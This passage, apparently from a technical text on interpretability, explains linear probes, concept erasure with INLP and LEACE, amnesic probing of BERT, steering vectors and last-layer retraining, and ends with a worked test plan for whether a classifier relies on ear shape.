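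φᵀWh = (Wᵀφ) · h

The vector Wᵀφ is the same for every text, so the information about France that reaches the output this way must lie along one fixed direction, which a linear probe can find. The same argument applies inside the network, because attention layers also use linear maps to copy information from one position in a text to another.

Saurez and colleagues replaced the linear head of a small transformer with a nonlinear one and trained the network on modular division. The network reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same features reached only about 20 per cent. With some other random seeds, the network arranged its numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. A nonlinear head therefore allows features that a linear probe can't decode, but doesn't require them. The low probe score could not have occurred with a linear head, because the head itself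 would have been a linear classifier with 95 per cent accuracy on those features.

Rodrigues and Kang's results fit this account. Their network computes its answer from one of its two states. On mazes, nonlinear probes outperformed linear ones only slightly on that state, but by up to 17 percentage points on the other.

The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem proves less than its name suggests. It covers only properties that a linear map can already recover, and for those the fixed direction follows almost directly from the definition. It doesn't show that a network must pass a given property through a linear map in a readable form. Most transformer layers also contain nonlinear parts, which could use information that no linear probe can find. Saurez and colleagues regard their explanation as complementary to an earlier one, which attributes linear structure to next-token prediction and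 gradient descent.

The architectural argument also doesn't explain why probes can detect properties that don't affect the output, such as whether a photograph was taken outdoors in the toy example. Layers with random weights already make digits easier to separate, and a linear classifier with more features than examples can usually fit any labels. Where the architectural argument applies, it identifies the direction that the head or the attention layer uses. A probe trained on labels can be just as accurate using a different direction, because other features often vary along with the property.

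## Testing whether the decision depends on a direction

Testing whether a network's output depends on a direction, rather than merely correlating with it, requires changing the features or the weights and observing the output. This is a test only if the result could have been different, but at the last layer the result can often be worked out in advance by algebra.

### When algebra fixes the result

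Moving the features h by t times the boundary normal n changes the margin by exactly t|n|². For example, the toy photograph has features (3, 1, 4), and the cat–dog boundary has normal n = (1, −1, 0). Subtracting 2n from the features gives (1, 3, 4), which lowers the cat–dog margin from 2 to −2 and changes the decision to dog. The same calculation works in an untrained network with random weights, so flipping a decision along the head's own normal checks little more than the arithmetic.

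The direction q of a named concept comes from labelled examples rather than from the head. Adding tq at the last layer changes the margin by t(n · q). For the toy network's outdoor direction, (0, 0, 1), this change is zero. We can calculate the change from the weights without running the network, so the remaining uncertainty is whether q represents the concept. If we add tq at an earlier layer, the change passes through nonlinear steps, so we have to run the rest of the network to find its effect.

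*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) requires that removing a concept be complete and leave everything else intact. Any intervention should also produce features that resemble those of real inputs, and its effect should exceed that of an arbitrary change of the same size.

### Removing a concept

Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced, trains a linear classifier to recognise the concept and then deletes the direction w that the classifier uses:

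h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w

The concept may still be predictable from other directions, so the method trains a new classifier on the projected features, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no new classifier predicts the concept better than chance.

The six photographs in the previous section have earlier-layer features (2, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 1) for the cats and the negatives of these for the dogs. The boundary with the widest gap has the normal (1, 1). Deleting that direction moves the cats to (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1.5, −1.5). Their average is now (0.5, −0.5) and the dogs' average is (−0.5, 0.5), so a second classifier can still learn something about the difference between the classes. Deleting the second classifier's direction moves every photograph to (0, 0), which removes all other information in the features along with the concept.

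*LEACE* (2023) gives a more efficient method, based on a theorem. If all groups have the same average feature vector, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, and the converse also holds. The proof of the first claim uses the convexity argument that also explained why features collapse. A linear classifier's average loss over a group is at least its loss at the group's average, so if all groups share one average, the classifier can do no better than give the same output for every input.

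The eraser makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the features:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, W whitens the features, P projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the concept's labels, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a concept with two values, let δ be the difference between the two group averages and Σ the covariance matrix of all the features. The formula then becomes

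h′ = h − [a · (h − μ) / (a · δ)] δ, with a = Σ⁻¹δ

So the eraser measures the concept along the covariance-corrected direction from the previous section, but moves the features along the difference of averages. In the example, it moves the cats to (1, −0.5), (−2, 1) and (1, −0.5), whose average is zero. The mean squared change is 5.8, compared with 8.3 for the two rounds of INLP.

Removing δ by ordinary perpendicular projection also makes the averages equal, with a change of 6.7. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

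### What erasure shows about a language model

Amnesic probing erases a property from a model's features and measures how much worse the model does its main task. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase properties from BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. When the words to be predicted were visible in the input, BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, yet erasing this property left word-prediction accuracy at 94 per cent. Erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced it to 62 per cent. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

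Any deletion can do damage, so a control experiment deleted the same number of random directions. For coarse parts of speech, the random deletions lowered accuracy only to 90 per cent, which suggests that BERT uses part of speech.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and the control results were less favourable to INLP. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1 per cent before any deletion.

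| Property erased | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | LEACE | Random, same number as LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Random deletions did more harm than INLP for two of the three properties, so the large drops in the INLP column are not evidence that BERT uses those two properties. INLP needed 779 and 765 projections to erase them, while LEACE needed only 41 and 45. With LEACE, erasing the property did more harm than random deletion in every case.

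The number of deleted directions matters because deleting k random directions out of d removes, on average, a fraction k/d of w · h for any weight vector w. In an experiment on BERT's 768 features, *LEACE* removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360. Deleting that many random directions would shrink the margins by about 2 and 47 per cent respectively.

The better method, LEACE, still supports the conclusion that BERT uses coarse parts of speech, but it gives a smaller estimate of the effect. The estimate was 32 percentage points in the original study, 21 in the repetition with INLP and 4 with LEACE. Reports of such an effect should therefore name the erasure method used.

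### Adding a direction

One can also add a direction and see whether the decision follows. In language models, researchers call this steering:

h′ = h + λs

The steering vector s is usually the average over examples that show a behaviour minus the average over examples that show its opposite, and λ sets the strength.

Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For example, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, with the tokens A and B as answers, and the margin between the tokens measures the preference for an immediate reward. Braun computed each vector from 250 pairs of examples, added it at layer 13 of 32, and measured the share of new prompts whose margin moved the wrong way. Steering worked on average for many behaviours, but its effect varied across prompts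 and was unreliable for many behaviours.

Such variation would be impossible at the last layer, because the vector would change every margin by the same amount, λ(n · s), and the share moving the wrong way would be either zero or 100 per cent. The differences between prompts must therefore arise in the layers after the intervention.

Two measurements on the training examples predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably. One was how closely the difference between the examples in each pair aligned with s. The other was how well s separated the two groups, measured as the gap between their averages divided by their typical standard deviation along s. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour, an explanation that the correlations fit but do not establish.

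Braun also built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, so successful steering does not show which direction the model itself uses.

A steering vector can change a classifier's margin without changing its decision. Suppose a vector lowers the cat–dog margin of every photograph by 1. This flips the decision for a cat photograph with a margin of 0.5 but not for one with a margin of 2. The flip rate therefore depends on how many inputs start near the boundary. A report should give it together with the average change in margin, the share of inputs whose margin moved the wrong way, and the same figures for random vectors of equal length.

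The strength also needs a justification, because if n · q is not exactly zero, a large enough step along q will flip the decision between the two classes, even if real inputs hardly vary along q. A natural limit is the distance between the two group averages, which corresponds to λ = 1.

### Changing the head and keeping the features

Suppose the toy network's third feature is 4 outdoors and 0 indoors, and that nearly all cats in a training set are indoors and nearly all dogs outdoors. A head might then learn the cat–dog margin

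h_1 − h_2 − 2h_3 + 4

An indoor cat, (3, 1, 0), gets a margin of 6, and an outdoor dog, (1, 3, 4), gets −6. But an outdoor cat, (3, 1, 4), gets −2, so the head classifies it as a dog, although its first two features are the same as any other cat's. A new head with the margin h_1 − h_2 classifies all three correctly without changing the features.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports this situation in real networks. One of the datasets it uses, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training set, 95 per cent of the birds have the background that matches their type. The two matched groups contain 3,498 and 1,057 images, while the corresponding mismatched groups contain only 184 and 56.

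They trained a ResNet-50 in the usual way, then replaced its head with one trained on held-out images in which all four combinations were equally common. They did the same with three other datasets.

| Dataset and misleading cue | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head | Average, old head | Average, new head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
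| Hair colour of celebrities: gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI): negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments: mentions of identity groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average weights each group by its frequency in the training data, where the misleading cue helps, so some drop in the average is expected.

Since the features stayed the same, they must already have contained what was needed to recognise birds on the wrong background, and the old boundary gave too much weight to something else. A related experiment that changed the images points to the same cause. A network trained on images in which 95 per cent of the birds had matching backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 per cent on ordinary test images, but 93.7 per cent when the same birds stood on plain grey. A network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds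 reached 94 per cent on grey, compared with 38.4 per cent on the ordinary images.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to make an ImageNet network rely more on shape and less on texture, but a new head helped much less than training the whole network. On images whose shape and texture suggest different classes, the original network's prediction matched the shape in 21.4 per cent of cases. A new head trained on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4 per cent. Much of the reliance on texture therefore seems to lie in the features.

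*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) later explained why retraining the head had sometimes helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Its first hypothesis was that the training features had collapsed onto averages dominated by the common groups (neural collapse), so features from held-out data might give a better boundary. But the features did not collapse, even after more than three times the usual training.

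Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set. Retraining the head brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. A new head is therefore at least as biased as the data it is trained on, so testing what the old head relied on this way requires examples in which the suspected cue and the class vary independently.

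Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, identify one reason a head may rely on the wrong feature. The usual penalty on squared weights favors high-variance features. If the background feature varies five times as much as the shape feature, it needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same influence on the margin, so it adds only a twenty-fifth as much to the penalty.

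Whitening the features before fitting the head removes this advantage. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points without background labels. Whitening helps only when the misleading feature is also the one that varies most. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, possibly because negation words do not produce a high-variance feature.

### How interventions mislead

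An edit can push the features outside the range that the network ever produces. In the toy training set, the first feature of every cat and dog is 1 or 3. Setting it to 0 creates a vector unlike any of them, while setting it to their average of 2 keeps it within the range. The output may change only because the later layers were not trained on such values. One sign of this is that random edits of the same size do similar damage. Another is that the edited vector lies much farther from its nearest real neighbours than real vectors lie from theirs. In language models, a visible sign is degraded text, which Braun notes can result from strong steering. LEACE reduces the risk by keeping the overall average and making the smallest edit, but it doesn't guarantee a realistic result.

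Information can also survive linear erasure in nonlinear form. Suppose one feature is 1 for cats with pointed ears and dogs with floppy ears, and −1 for cats with floppy ears and dogs with pointed ears. If the four groups are equally large, the feature has the same average for pointed and floppy ears, so linear erasure leaves it unchanged. But among cats alone, ear shape can be read perfectly from the feature, and a later layer with information about the species can use it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasure over all the data from erasure within each class.

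This may explain a result in *LEACE*. Erasing gender from features of short biographies reduced the typical gap between women and men in a profession classifier's hit rate from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased features, the gap rose to 0.158.

Probes fitted within each class and small nonlinear probes can detect such remnants. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of nonlinear probes to erase what they detect. But *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can stop every nonlinear probe without damaging the features, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

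Removing one concept may remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues erased a property with INLP, gave BERT the property's correct labels as extra input, and retrained its output layer. Full recovery would mean an accuracy of about 97 or 98 per cent, since the extra labels raise accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without erasure. Accuracy recovered to 97 per cent for coarse parts of speech but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so INLP had removed more than those relations. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that after erasure with LEACE, accuracy recovered to almost 97 per cent for all three properties. If the concept correlates with the class itself, a variant called SPLINCE can erase it while preserving the covariance between the features and the class labels.

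Later layers may rebuild information that an edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers after it lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. An unchanged output after such an edit therefore doesn't show that the model can do without the property, but probing all the later layers reveals whether they recovered it.

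*LEACE* addresses this by erasing the concept at every layer, fitting each eraser after applying the earlier ones. In the language model LLaMA 13B, erasing parts of speech this way raised the error in predicting text from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte, while random deletions of the same size left it at 0.66. An older eraser, which also equalises the averages but ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.26. The size of the measured effect therefore depends on the eraser, even when linear erasure is complete.

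### A test plan for ear shape

Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for falsifiable interpretability claims. The claim "the model tells cats from dogs by ear shape" can be made falsifiable by first defining "by". Here it means that ear shape accounts for at least half of the average difference in margin between cats and dogs. Researchers must choose this threshold before seeing the results.

1. Collect held-out photographs in four groups of equal size: cats and dogs, each with pointed and with folded or floppy ears. Huskies and Scottish Fold cats supply the unusual combinations. Record the cat–dog margin in each group.
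2. Edit the photographs so that cats get floppy ears and dogs get pointed ears, and measure the change in margin. As controls, redraw the ears in their original shape, and make an equally large edit elsewhere on the animal.
3. At an earlier layer, fit LEACE to the ear-shape labels of a separate set with the same four groups. Check with linear and nonlinear probes, within each species and at every later layer, that ear shape is no longer readable. If it returns, erase it at the later layers too.
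4. Compare the loss of cat–dog accuracy with the loss from many random deletions of the same rank, and from erasing fur texture, a likely rival. Then repeat the ear edits with the eraser in place. If the erased directions carried ear shape to the decision, the edits should now hardly move the margin.
5. Without the eraser, add the difference between the pointed-ear and floppy-ear averages at the same layer, and subtract it. Record flips, changes in margin and wrong-way movements, along with those for random vectors of the same length.
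6. Train a new head on the separate set of four balanced groups. If it corrects the errors on pointed-eared dogs and floppy-eared cats, the features already contained other evidence of species, and the old boundary relied too much on ears.

If editing the ears moves the margin but erasing the chosen directions does not reduce this effect, the model uses ear shape, but not through those directions. If erasure lowers accuracy but editing the ears does not move the margin, the directions probably represent something correlated with ear shape, such as breed.

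Step 2 determines whether the claim holds. Suppose the average margin is 2 for cats and −2 for dogs, a difference of 4. If giving cats floppy ears lowers their average to −1 and giving dogs pointed ears raises theirs to 1, while the control edits change little, ear shape accounts for three quarters of the difference and the claim holds. If the averages move only to 1.7 and −1.7, ear shape accounts for less than a tenth of the difference and the claim is false, even if a probe detects ear shape perfectly and steering along its direction flips every decision.
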